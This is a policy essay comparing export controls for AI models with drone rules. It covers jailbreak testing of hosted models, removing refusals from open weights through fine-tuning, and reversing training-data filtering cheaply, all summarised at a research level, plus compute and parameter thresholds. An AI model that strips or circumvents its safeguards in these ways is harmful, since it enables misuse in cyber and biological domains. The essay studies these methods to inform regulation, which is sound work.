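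The evidence is mixed on how hard it is to get around a model's safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner also tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect attackers before they succeed.

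Within days of the launch, a reported bypass led to the government's June letter. Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which wants to sell the product, and blocking a known technique is easier than blocking a new one. Still, Anthropic changed the safeguards for every customer in under three weeks, while the seller of a drone has no comparable way to repair a restriction after delivery.

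The safeguards also make Fable less capable at some harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), compares the September models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long computing tasks in areas such as physics simulation and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of the gap could be chance. But paddo quotes Anthropic as attributing it to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although the benchmark does not test hacking. The restriction is therefore more substantial than a written instruction, because it measurably weakens the product the customer receives.

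#### What hosted safeguards leave open

The safeguards do not keep customers to a particular role. An airline with API access could build a help desk on Monday and a tool for screening job applicants on Tuesday by writing new instructions. The classifiers on Anthropic's list would probably not react, because neither job involves cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. For a customer with direct access to the API, the model's everyday role is therefore easier to change than a drone's. The provider can, however, make the model refuse a short list of tasks fairly consistently.

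A finished product can restrict its users much more than direct access to the underlying model would. Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to its business customers, scans software for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1, but most of those customers cannot use that model directly and receive only the scan results and suggested repairs. Because the provider controls the product as well as the weights, the product's defensive role can partly limit how customers use it, even though the underlying model is highly capable. The results could still be misused, because a list of flaws also helps attackers.

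### Changing a model after its weights are released

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has no classifier to get round, only the refusals trained into the model.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed that the attacker had machine-learning experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

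The model's refusals were easy to remove. After further training, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already available to the public. Once one person has modified a model and released it, others can use it without repeating the work, whereas each aircraft has to be converted separately.

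Adding new ability was much harder. For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material and taught it to make better use of a web browser. It improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. However, it beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on only one of the company's own four biology tests, by a single point. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

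The gains were even smaller in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither the trained model nor o3 completed any of the more realistic exercises on simulated networks without hints. Most of the trained model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which training on hacking did little to fix.

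In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model fell short of the threshold in both fields.

The study suggests a parallel with drones, though Wallace and colleagues do not draw it. Removing a model's refusals is like replacing a drone's camera with a bomb, while adding substantial new ability is more like increasing the weight the drone can carry. In both cases, the buyer can easily use what the maker built in but has difficulty going far beyond it. If this holds generally, an official deciding whether to license a model's weights should assess what the model can do with its refusals removed, and treat the refusals as very little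 protection.

The reassuring half of the result deserves caution. OpenAI was testing its own product shortly before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that their software tools were simple, and that they did not try training the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had originally filtered out. More importantly, the conversion was tolerable because gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous, and its safeguards contributed almost nothing. Developers have since published the weights of much larger models, such as Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

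### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a buyer can remove a model's refusals but struggles to add abilities, a developer could try to prevent the dangerous ability from forming. The usual method is to filter material on the dangerous subject out of the training text. This would change the model's capability and not just its role. A drone maker does roughly the same thing by designing an airframe too small to carry a nuclear warhead.

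In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough early test on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering the training text for some of them to remove documents on dangerous areas of biology. The filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but on one kind of question about weapons-related biology they did no better than chance.

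O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after their original training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering also remained effective after further training on unrelated text, which quickly weakened one of the leading alternatives. This matters to ordinary buyers because a company could otherwise accidentally disable a safeguard when adapting a model to its own documents.

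But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood supplied information combined with further training. The tests also measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, which is only part of what a person would need to make one.

#### The price of putting it back

Filtering training data is far more durable than the alternatives, but it is still cheap to undo. The attack took ten thousand training steps, but it used only about 0.06% as much text as the models' original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing, provided that suitable training data were available.

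Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, and developers typically publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models.

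Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took between 12 and 20 hours on a single H100, a type of advanced AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The training slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. The 3-billion-parameter model needed at least 30 times as much computation as the one with 150 million, so larger models might be considerably more expensive to convert. But even a thousandfold increase would bring the cost to less than $80,000, which is trivial for a government.

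The need for data may be the more important barrier. A buyer can restore a model's knowledge of viral proteins because their sequences are in public databases. Filtering could be much harder to reverse where the missing material is secret or is mainly unwritten laboratory skill, though much of that would probably never have been in the training text.

#### Attempts to make it last

Filtering out only some of the training data on a subject may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

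Filtering training data more precisely seems to work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and passages, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. It also warns that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and recommends against relying on filtering alone.

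*DETER* (November 2026) describes a method that filters out a subject and also actively suppresses it during training. In models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the suppression made the subject harder to relearn through further training. The experiment used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. It is still unknown whether the method would work on those abilities or in much larger models.

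Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists an open question about whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. A model can write software without knowing anything about viral proteins, but it would probably be a poor programmer if it knew nothing about software flaws. A developer may therefore have no practical way to publish useful weights without the kind of dangerous ability that Anthropic's cyber safeguards were mainly meant to address.

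### Where a role is stable

The effort needed to change a system's use differs greatly between an aircraft, a set of weights and an API account.

| | Aircraft | Weights in the buyer's hands | Access through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $50,000 for an armed kit aeroplane, by Gormley and Speier's estimate. A nuclear warhead would cost vastly more | Under $100 in computing to restore filtered knowledge in small models. Wallace and colleagues assumed at least $1 million for a serious attempt to add ability | Mainly the time spent looking for a way past the safeguards |
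| Time | Over a year for the Predator, from the start of work to combat | Less than a day for the small models tested | Unpredictable: no universal bypass in 1,000 hours of paid testing, but a reported bypass within days of launch |
| Skill | Aircraft and weapons engineering | Machine learning, and expert knowledge if the aim is new ability | Persistence and knowledge of how models respond |
| Visibility | Test flights, new equipment and purchases of parts | Almost none on a private computer | The provider sees the requests, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days |
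| Spread | One aircraft at a time | Unlimited copies of the altered model | Ends when the provider closes the account or blocks the technique |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the $50,000 buys a complete flying machine, while the $100 covers only computing time for someone who already has the model, the data and the expertise. The API column depends heavily on one company's safeguards, and another provider's could be much weaker. But the differences in visibility and spread do not depend on the exact prices.

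A model's role is not meaningfully stable once a buyer has its weights, because the buyer can cheaply and privately remove the refusals and then pass on the altered model. Filtering the training data may limit what the buyer can recover, but so far researchers have shown this only for small models and certain kinds of knowledge, and a determined buyer could usually afford to reverse it. A government that licensed powerful weights because the buyer planned to run a help desk would be relying almost entirely on the buyer's good faith.

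An unarmed drone's role is moderately stable. Its owner can change it, but usually needs months, engineers and a weapon, and has to repeat part of the work for each aircraft. This delay gives the exporting government a chance to notice and stop supplying spare parts. The delay has some value against a campaign with many armed drones, but much less against nuclear delivery, because a single large drone could be enough and its owner might convert it only shortly before using it.

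Hosted access has the most stable limits of the three, as long as they concern specific dangerous uses and the provider keeps improving its safeguards. But these limits restrict only the customer. Anthropic can turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 for anyone it chooses, and did so for its trusted partners by changing which safeguards applied. An export rule that gave credit for hosted safeguards would therefore have to cover the provider's decisions about whom to exempt, as well as what customers try to do.

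## What fixed thresholds catch and what they miss

If a buyer can change a system's role after the sale, a licensing official has good reason to prefer a number that the buyer cannot change. But a fixed threshold catches some systems that pose little danger and misses others that pose a lot, and moving it usually reduces one error while increasing the other. A lower payload limit for drones, for instance, would catch more weapons but also more mapping aircraft. This tradeoff is less severe when the measured quantity closely tracks the danger.

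### Five drones and the 500 kg line

The table applies the missile regime's definitions to five well-known drones. The figures for the Global Hawk and the Predator come from the U.S. Air Force, and those for the Reaper come from General Atomics' *Predator B MQ 9 Reaper datasheet*. Baykar, the Turkish maker of the Bayraktar TB2, lists the drone's payload as 150 kg. The row for the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that dives into its target and explodes, uses rounded outside estimates because reliable official data are scarce.

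| Drone | Payload | Range or endurance | Weapons | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | 1,360 kg | 22,800 km | None | I |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 386 kg inside, 1,700 kg outside | 27 hours | Missiles and guided bombs | I |
| MQ-1B Predator | 204 kg | 1,240 km | Two missiles | II |
| Bayraktar TB2 | 150 kg | 27 hours | Small guided bombs | II |
| Shahed-136 | About 50 kg | Perhaps 1,000 to 2,500 km | Built-in warhead | II |

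The Reaper's datasheet gives no range figure, but the aircraft can fly for 27 hours, so it would need an average speed of only about 11 km/h to cover 300 km. A full load of bombs would shorten the flight, but not enough to bring the range below 300 km.

The TB2's classification depends on how officials measure range. Under the Annex, they must ignore data links, and at a cruising speed of about 130 km/h the TB2 could fly some 3,500 km in one direction. If they instead used the reach of its radio link, which is less than 300 km by Baykar's figures, the aircraft would not be on the list as a complete system. Only a very large error in the estimates would change the result for the Shahed, because the whole aircraft weighs about 200 kg and so cannot carry 500 kg.

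Three of the four armed drones therefore fall into the milder class, while the unarmed Global Hawk falls into the strict one. The Reaper is also in the strict class, but for a different reason, the weight it can lift. Its job is quite different from the Global Hawk's. Crews use it mainly to strike targets and only secondarily to collect intelligence, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020).

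The five aircraft show that no payload limit could separate armed drones from unarmed ones, since any limit low enough to catch the armed Predator also catches the unarmed Global Hawk. A sample of five famous aircraft can't be used to estimate an error rate.

#### Is the Predator in Category I?

Some sources put the Predator in Category I, the strict class. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, a reference page last reviewed in March 2021, lists the Predator and the Reaper among the drones that the United States stopped treating as Category I under its 2020 speed test.

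The Air Force's figures suggest the opposite, though the margin is smaller than the listed payload implies. An empty Predator weighs 512 kg and has a maximum take-off weight of 1,020 kg, which leaves 508 kg for fuel and payload. Full tanks take up 302 kg of that and leave 206 kg, so the listed payload of 204 kg is what the aircraft carries with full tanks. The Annex requires officials to consider what it could carry with less fuel.

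The Predator burns 302 kg of fuel over 1,240 km, or about 0.24 kg per km, so a 300 km flight uses 73 kg and leaves 435 kg for payload. The listed range may be too low, since an aircraft that flies for 24 hours at the Predator's cruising speed of 135 km/h covers more than 3,200 km. If it can fly that far on the same fuel, a 300 km flight takes only 28 kg, and the payload rises to 480 kg. An older sheet, the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*, describes a version with shorter wings and a range of 454 miles (about 730 km), which would reduce the payload to roughly 380 kg.

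To carry 500 kg for 300 km, a Predator would have to make the flight on 8 kg of fuel, and its airframe would have to support more than twice its listed load. On these figures it belongs in Category II, unless it contains a Category I part. The confusion may arise partly because General Atomics also calls the much larger Reaper the "Predator B".

#### The regime's own aim

The 500 kg line represents the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and was never meant to separate armed drones from unarmed ones. It correctly sorts every drone in the table by whether it could carry such a warhead. The Global Hawk and the Reaper could, and the other three could not.

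The 500 kg threshold works less well for smaller warheads. The American W80, made for cruise missiles, weighs about 130 kg, which a Predator could lift. This gap probably matters little, because a state that can build a warhead that small can usually build something to carry it. The threshold still works well for a country's first bomb, because a 500 kg warhead needs as much lift today as it did in 1987.

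The strict line misses many aircraft that could deliver chemical or biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the members' task became harder when they extended the regime to these weapons in January 1993. Until then they had denied buyers one specific capability, but now they had to make a more subjective judgement about a buyer's intentions, because so many more aircraft can carry a light load. All five drones in the table can fly 300 km, so each is at least in Category II. The regime thus accepts that the strict line will miss some aircraft and relies on case-by-case judgement to deal with them.

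The 500 kg threshold does badly at catching drones used in conventional attacks. Russia has launched tens of thousands of Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukraine. It takes 27 Shaheds to carry as much as one Global Hawk, but an attacker can send hundreds in a night, and the threshold applies to what each aircraft can carry, regardless of how many there are. The rule was not meant to control conventional arms, which have their own regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Still, it is little help to a government trying to judge which drone sales are likely to get people killed.

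### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone can check a drone's payload with scales. Training compute leaves no trace that a buyer could weigh, but outsiders can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more.

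*N* can be much smaller than the model's total size. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any one token.

A model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

That is about one-eleventh of the 10^26 threshold and just under the 10^25 at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach 10^26.

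The formula agrees fairly well with more careful estimates. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24, and later training probably accounts for most of the difference.

The next table covers AI models in roughly the way the first covered drones. Epoch AI calls the figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a "speculative guesstimate". The figure for GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is the most computation its 32 training chips could have done at full speed over about four weeks of training. Evo 2 is a biology model.

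| Model | Job | Training compute | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Weather forecasts | At most 2 × 10^22 | At least 4,700 times |
| Evo 2 | Predicting and writing DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 4 × 10^24 | 25 times |
| Invented example | General | 9 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| o1 | General | Perhaps 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 times |

The American rule of January 2025 would not have covered any of these models, including o1, which had been among the most capable in the world a few months earlier. This was partly deliberate, because the rule was meant for the next generation.

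### How ability comes apart from the count

The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas a heavier payload always needs more lift. R1 came close to o1 on some tests about four months after o1 first appeared, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Olmo 3, another of Epoch AI's examples, beat the best other open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, which by the formula means a sixth of the compute.

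Some of these savings come from better algorithms and better data. A count of the final training run also leaves out the experiments that led to these improvements. Epoch AI reports that at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, experiments use much more computing than the final runs.

If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then in a little over two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only the invented model's 9 × 10^24. The real rate varies by skill and is hard to measure, but at a similar rate a legal threshold would need revising far more often than the missile regime has revised any of its rules.

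#### Distillation

Training a model on an existing model's answers saves even more compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to another model. For a student model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, more than 100,000 times below the threshold. The student's earlier training also counts towards its total and takes much more compute. But the compute used to train the original model would normally count only towards that model's total, although the student benefits from it.

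The copies come closer to the original on some tests than on others. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where R1 scored 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the student scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. The gap on MATH is smaller partly because MATH is easy for recent models. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the same student scored 55.5% against R1's 79.8%. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that distillation saves much more compute when the developer wants one narrow skill than when the developer wants general ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for general ability by a factor of several, probably less than ten.

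A compute threshold can miss dangerous models because a person planning harm may need only one skill. A small model that is good at finding software flaws and poor at everything else would take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but could still be worth controlling.

#### Computing at run time

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so the invented model uses 10^11 operations per token. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning about a single problem, it uses 10^17 operations, which is 90 million times less than its training took. Its owner could use a thousand times as many operations on the problem, or run a thousand copies at once, without changing the count of training operations.

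According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of agent work the world's AI chips can do grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A limit on each model does not account for how many copies its owner can run, just as a limit on each aircraft does not account for how many Shaheds its owner can use.

#### What compute still measures

Training compute is still a useful measure. Epoch AI regards it as the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing can fully make up the difference. Among models of the same age, one trained with 10^26 operations is likely to be more capable than one trained with 9 × 10^24.

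Epoch AI notes that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones trained with the most compute, and it thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. A compute threshold can therefore catch an inefficient model and miss a better one trained with less compute.

A threshold that tracked ability perfectly would still be an imperfect guide to harm, because a highly capable model can be on sale for months without a visible rise in everyday crime. In polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026, American adults were no more likely to report cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched. This is limited evidence, since Fable 5 had safeguards and a survey of individuals would not detect a break-in at a power company.

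### Looking for a Global Hawk among AI models

The closest AI counterpart of the Global Hawk would be a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that can do only one harmless job. It is hard to tell whether one exists, because companies that build driving systems or video generators seldom publish their training compute. The two narrow models in the table are far below that threshold, and the cost of reaching it is a reason to expect that most others are too. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million. To spend that much on a narrow model, a company would have to believe that the job was worth the money and that more computation would keep improving the results. Exceptions are perhaps most likely in driving and video.

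If a narrow model is ever trained with enough compute to cross the threshold, the case for exempting it will be stronger than the case for exempting the Global Hawk. The Global Hawk's lift could be used to carry a warhead, whatever the aircraft does now. But a weather model trained with 10^26 operations on atmospheric data would have no skill at writing attack software, and a buyer who wanted that skill would have to redo nearly all the training. A rule could easily avoid catching such narrow models by covering only general-purpose ones, as the EU's presumption of systemic risk does.

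An airline's help-desk model is different because a buyer of its weights gets the general model underneath. An official is therefore right to classify the weights by that general model.

The seller of a harmless AI product may also be able to get below the threshold without ruining the product, which the maker of a Global Hawk cannot do. Cutting the aircraft's payload by two-thirds would make it unfit for its job, but a help desk probably doesn't need a frontier model. Its seller could distil a small model that handles luggage questions well and most other things badly, and that model would rightly fall below the threshold. A compute threshold may therefore burden harmless AI products less than the 500 kg payload threshold burdens surveillance drones, at least where the product does not need the newest abilities. Tools for scientific research or for defending computer networks often will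 need them, so their makers would not have this option.

### Biology models and a lower line

The most worrying narrow models are trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also uses 10^23 operations to define a "large-scale" model of any kind, and notes that some regulatory frameworks do the same.

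Evo 2 is above the biology threshold but below the general one. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners published the model's weights in February 2025. Scientists can use it to predict whether a mutation is harmful and to write new stretches of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each counted as one token. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the biology threshold and about 1/45 of the general one.

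Catching Evo 2 may have been an error, because its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. A version trained with those viruses would have needed almost the same computation, so the 10^23 threshold would have treated the two alike. One can defend that, since Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring viral data to protein models cost them less than $100 in computing, but it means developers gain nothing under the rule by excluding the data.

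The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Training a protein model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion amino acids would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. If the training data were mainly from viruses, the model might well be more useful for making a dangerous virus than a much larger model trained on data from plants and bacteria.

The lower threshold also left a gap for general-purpose models. It applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a general model with strong biological skills would fall under the looser limit. Biologists no longer rely on specialised models alone. Epoch AI reports that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using large language models, though this may mean only that a chatbot edited the text. Nearly as many acknowledge these models as acknowledge specialised tools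 such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

These mistakes were tolerable under the 2023 order because a developer above the threshold only had to report to the government. If the same threshold had triggered a presumption of denial, it would have stopped much ordinary research from crossing borders. The order's lower threshold for biology models resembles the missile regime's entry for drones with spray tanks, which also sets a lower bar for systems suited to one particular danger. Exports under that entry face case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

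### China's three tests

China's draft catalogue would restrict a large model that meets any one of three tests: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a top-ten world ranking. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item review of the draft's annex, the ranking depends on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The Ministry of Commerce has not named the models it expects to cover, so outsiders have to work out which models each test would cover.

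The compute test would probably catch no Chinese model released so far. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts Kimi K3, one of the largest, at a little less than twice the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which implies roughly 3 trillion parameters. If Kimi K3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, as R1 did, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the limit. Both assumptions could be wrong, and a long period of later training would raise the total. Outsiders also have trouble checking the total, because much of China's computing is "opaque to standard measurement tools", according to chinaaidispatch's *The Dark Pool*, though the ministry could presumably ask for the records.

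The size test catches more models, including the three that Rong's article puts above the limit, but it is less closely related to ability. Kimi K2.6 has only 1 trillion parameters, yet chinaaidispatch reports that it led tests of agentic coding in April 2026. According to scaling01, the pace of AI progress has changed at most twice in about five years, with the first reasoning models in 2024 and, more doubtfully, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and neither change had anything to do with model size.

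Size and compute can even give opposite answers. Two invented models, both trained on 30 trillion tokens, show how:

- A mixture of experts with 3 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes 9 × 10^24 operations. It fails the compute test by a factor of 11 but passes the size test.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations. It passes the compute test but has only half the parameters that the size test requires.

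The second would very likely be more capable. Chinese developers have favoured the first design, and *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes them moving further towards very large models while competing hard on price. The size test will therefore probably catch more models each year, whether or not they are dangerous.

The ranking test does not go out of date as a threshold based on a number of operations does, but it compares a model with its competitors instead of measuring how dangerous it is. If every leading model could break into power stations, the eleventh-best could still be exported from China without a licence. The top ten would need licences even if none of them had that ability. A model that is outstanding at one dangerous task but ordinary at everything else could also be left off the list.

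Some of these gaps matter less because a model has to escape all three tests to avoid the restriction. In the missile regime, by contrast, a drone enters Category I only if it can carry 500 kg *and* fly 300 km with it, so a balloon that lifts a tonne for 50 km stays out, as does a Shahed that flies 1,000 km with 50 kg. Joining tests with "and" excludes more harmless systems but also misses more dangerous ones. China's "or" does the reverse, and the crudest test can restrict a harmless model by itself. For example, a cheap, mediocre 3-trillion-parameter model useful mainly for customer service would need a licence because of its size alone.

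## Whether a role can be defined and checked

A government could exempt customer service from its export rules, so that a cheap model would not need a licence merely because of its size. The usual objection to such exemptions is that nobody can define a role precisely enough for a rule, or check it once the product is abroad. Drafters of export rules have defined purposes for decades, with fair success for products that do one job. Whether anyone can check a purpose depends largely on who holds the product after the sale.

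### Purpose in a control list

The American control list already contains an exemption much like one for customer service. Entry 5D001.e, as printed in the Federal Register (2022), covers software that helps police search communications data for a particular person and map that person's contacts or movements. A phone company's billing system holds some of the same data, such as who called whom, so the entry excludes software specially designed for billing, mobile payments or banking. Officials can usually recognise a surveillance tool by its design, because the entry covers only software that receives its data through an interface built for police requests.

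If the design is ambiguous, an exporter may need evidence of what the developers intended. The American definition of "specially designed" excludes software that its developers meant for general use, if documents from the time of development show this. Contracts, marketing plans and patent applications can all count, and they would be hard for a company to fabricate years later.

The developer of a frontier model could easily produce such documents, because it did intend the model for general use. The exclusion makes sense for a word processor, which adds little to a weapon, but a control on AI models that relied on this definition would exempt the products that governments worry about most.

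The "required" test for controlled technology has a similar gap. A missile maker might use a general-purpose model to write guidance software, but the same model could also write software for an online shop, so it is not "peculiarly responsible" for the missile's performance. SIPRI suggests that exporters also ask whether building a model into a larger system lets that system perform tasks with a high potential for misuse. This question is more promising because a targeting system has a role even if the model inside it is general-purpose.

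#### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on role much more heavily than export law does. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An authority can therefore determine the purpose by reading these documents. If another company gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose, that company takes on the provider's legal duties. This transfer of duties handles changes of role fairly well inside the EU, but an export rule could not rely on it when the buyer is abroad.

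The definition is of little help when a provider offers a model for almost any use. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no separate rules for such models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which became more urgent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The final text identifies a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform competently, which is a test of capability. The Act's history suggests that role cannot be the only basis for regulating AI, but role may still be useful, since lawmakers kept the list of high-risk uses in the same negotiations.

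### Intrusion software

The closest precedent for sorting AI models by purpose is probably the attempt to control hacking tools. In 2013, after European companies had reportedly been selling spying tools to repressive governments, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". The members defined this as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or makes a program carry out instructions from outside.

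The members controlled the platforms for delivering and commanding intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, which might be on a victim's phone without the victim's knowledge.

In May 2015 BIS proposed a rule to put this into American law. It would have required licences for nearly every destination, with a presumption of denial for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its later summary in the Federal Register, many commenters thought the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the intended items. They also expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and some warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research.

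An example shows why the researchers were alarmed. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's web browser and writes a short program that uses it to take control of the browser, to prove the flaw is real. The researcher then sends the company an explanation of how the program works. That explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to Germany is an export. A criminal who wanted to attack the browser would need much the same explanation.

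The platforms were just as hard to separate, because legitimate and malicious users wanted the same performance and no technical parameter could have distinguished them. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Both testers and spies need software that gets past defences, stays hidden and takes commands from a distance. Criminals often use pirated copies of commercial testing tools.

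#### The 2017 revision

The United States did not amend its proposal. It went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 and negotiated changes to the text, which the regime published in December 2017:

- The entries for hardware and software now referred to "command and control", which limited them more closely to tools that someone could use maliciously.
- A note excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", so the Texan researcher could write to the browser company without a licence.
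- Another note excluded products designed for, and limited to, basic software updates. An update tool also delivers code to a distant computer and changes how its programs run.

The first change narrowed the technical description, while each of the two notes exempts a role. The disclosure note is more unusual because it depends on why two people are exchanging information. The same document can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the browser's maker and controlled when the researcher sells it to a broker.

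BIS issued a revised rule in October 2021 and received 12 comments, fewer than before. The drop suggests that the revision had answered most of the objections, though some critics may have lost interest. The final American rule took effect in May 2022, nine years after the members first agreed on the wording.

#### An exception that depends on permission

The American rule pairs the new entries with License Exception ACE, which allows exports of these tools to most destinations without a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or most government users in a longer list of countries of concern. In some of those countries, including China and Russia, it also excludes most private buyers. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries there can still receive most of the tools.

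Whatever the destination, an exporter also cannot use the exception if it "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the tool to interfere with information or computer systems without the owner's permission. This condition avoids the question of whether a tool is offensive or defensive. A penetration tester and a criminal may run the same program against the same bank, but only the tester has a contract with the bank, which an exporter can ask to see.

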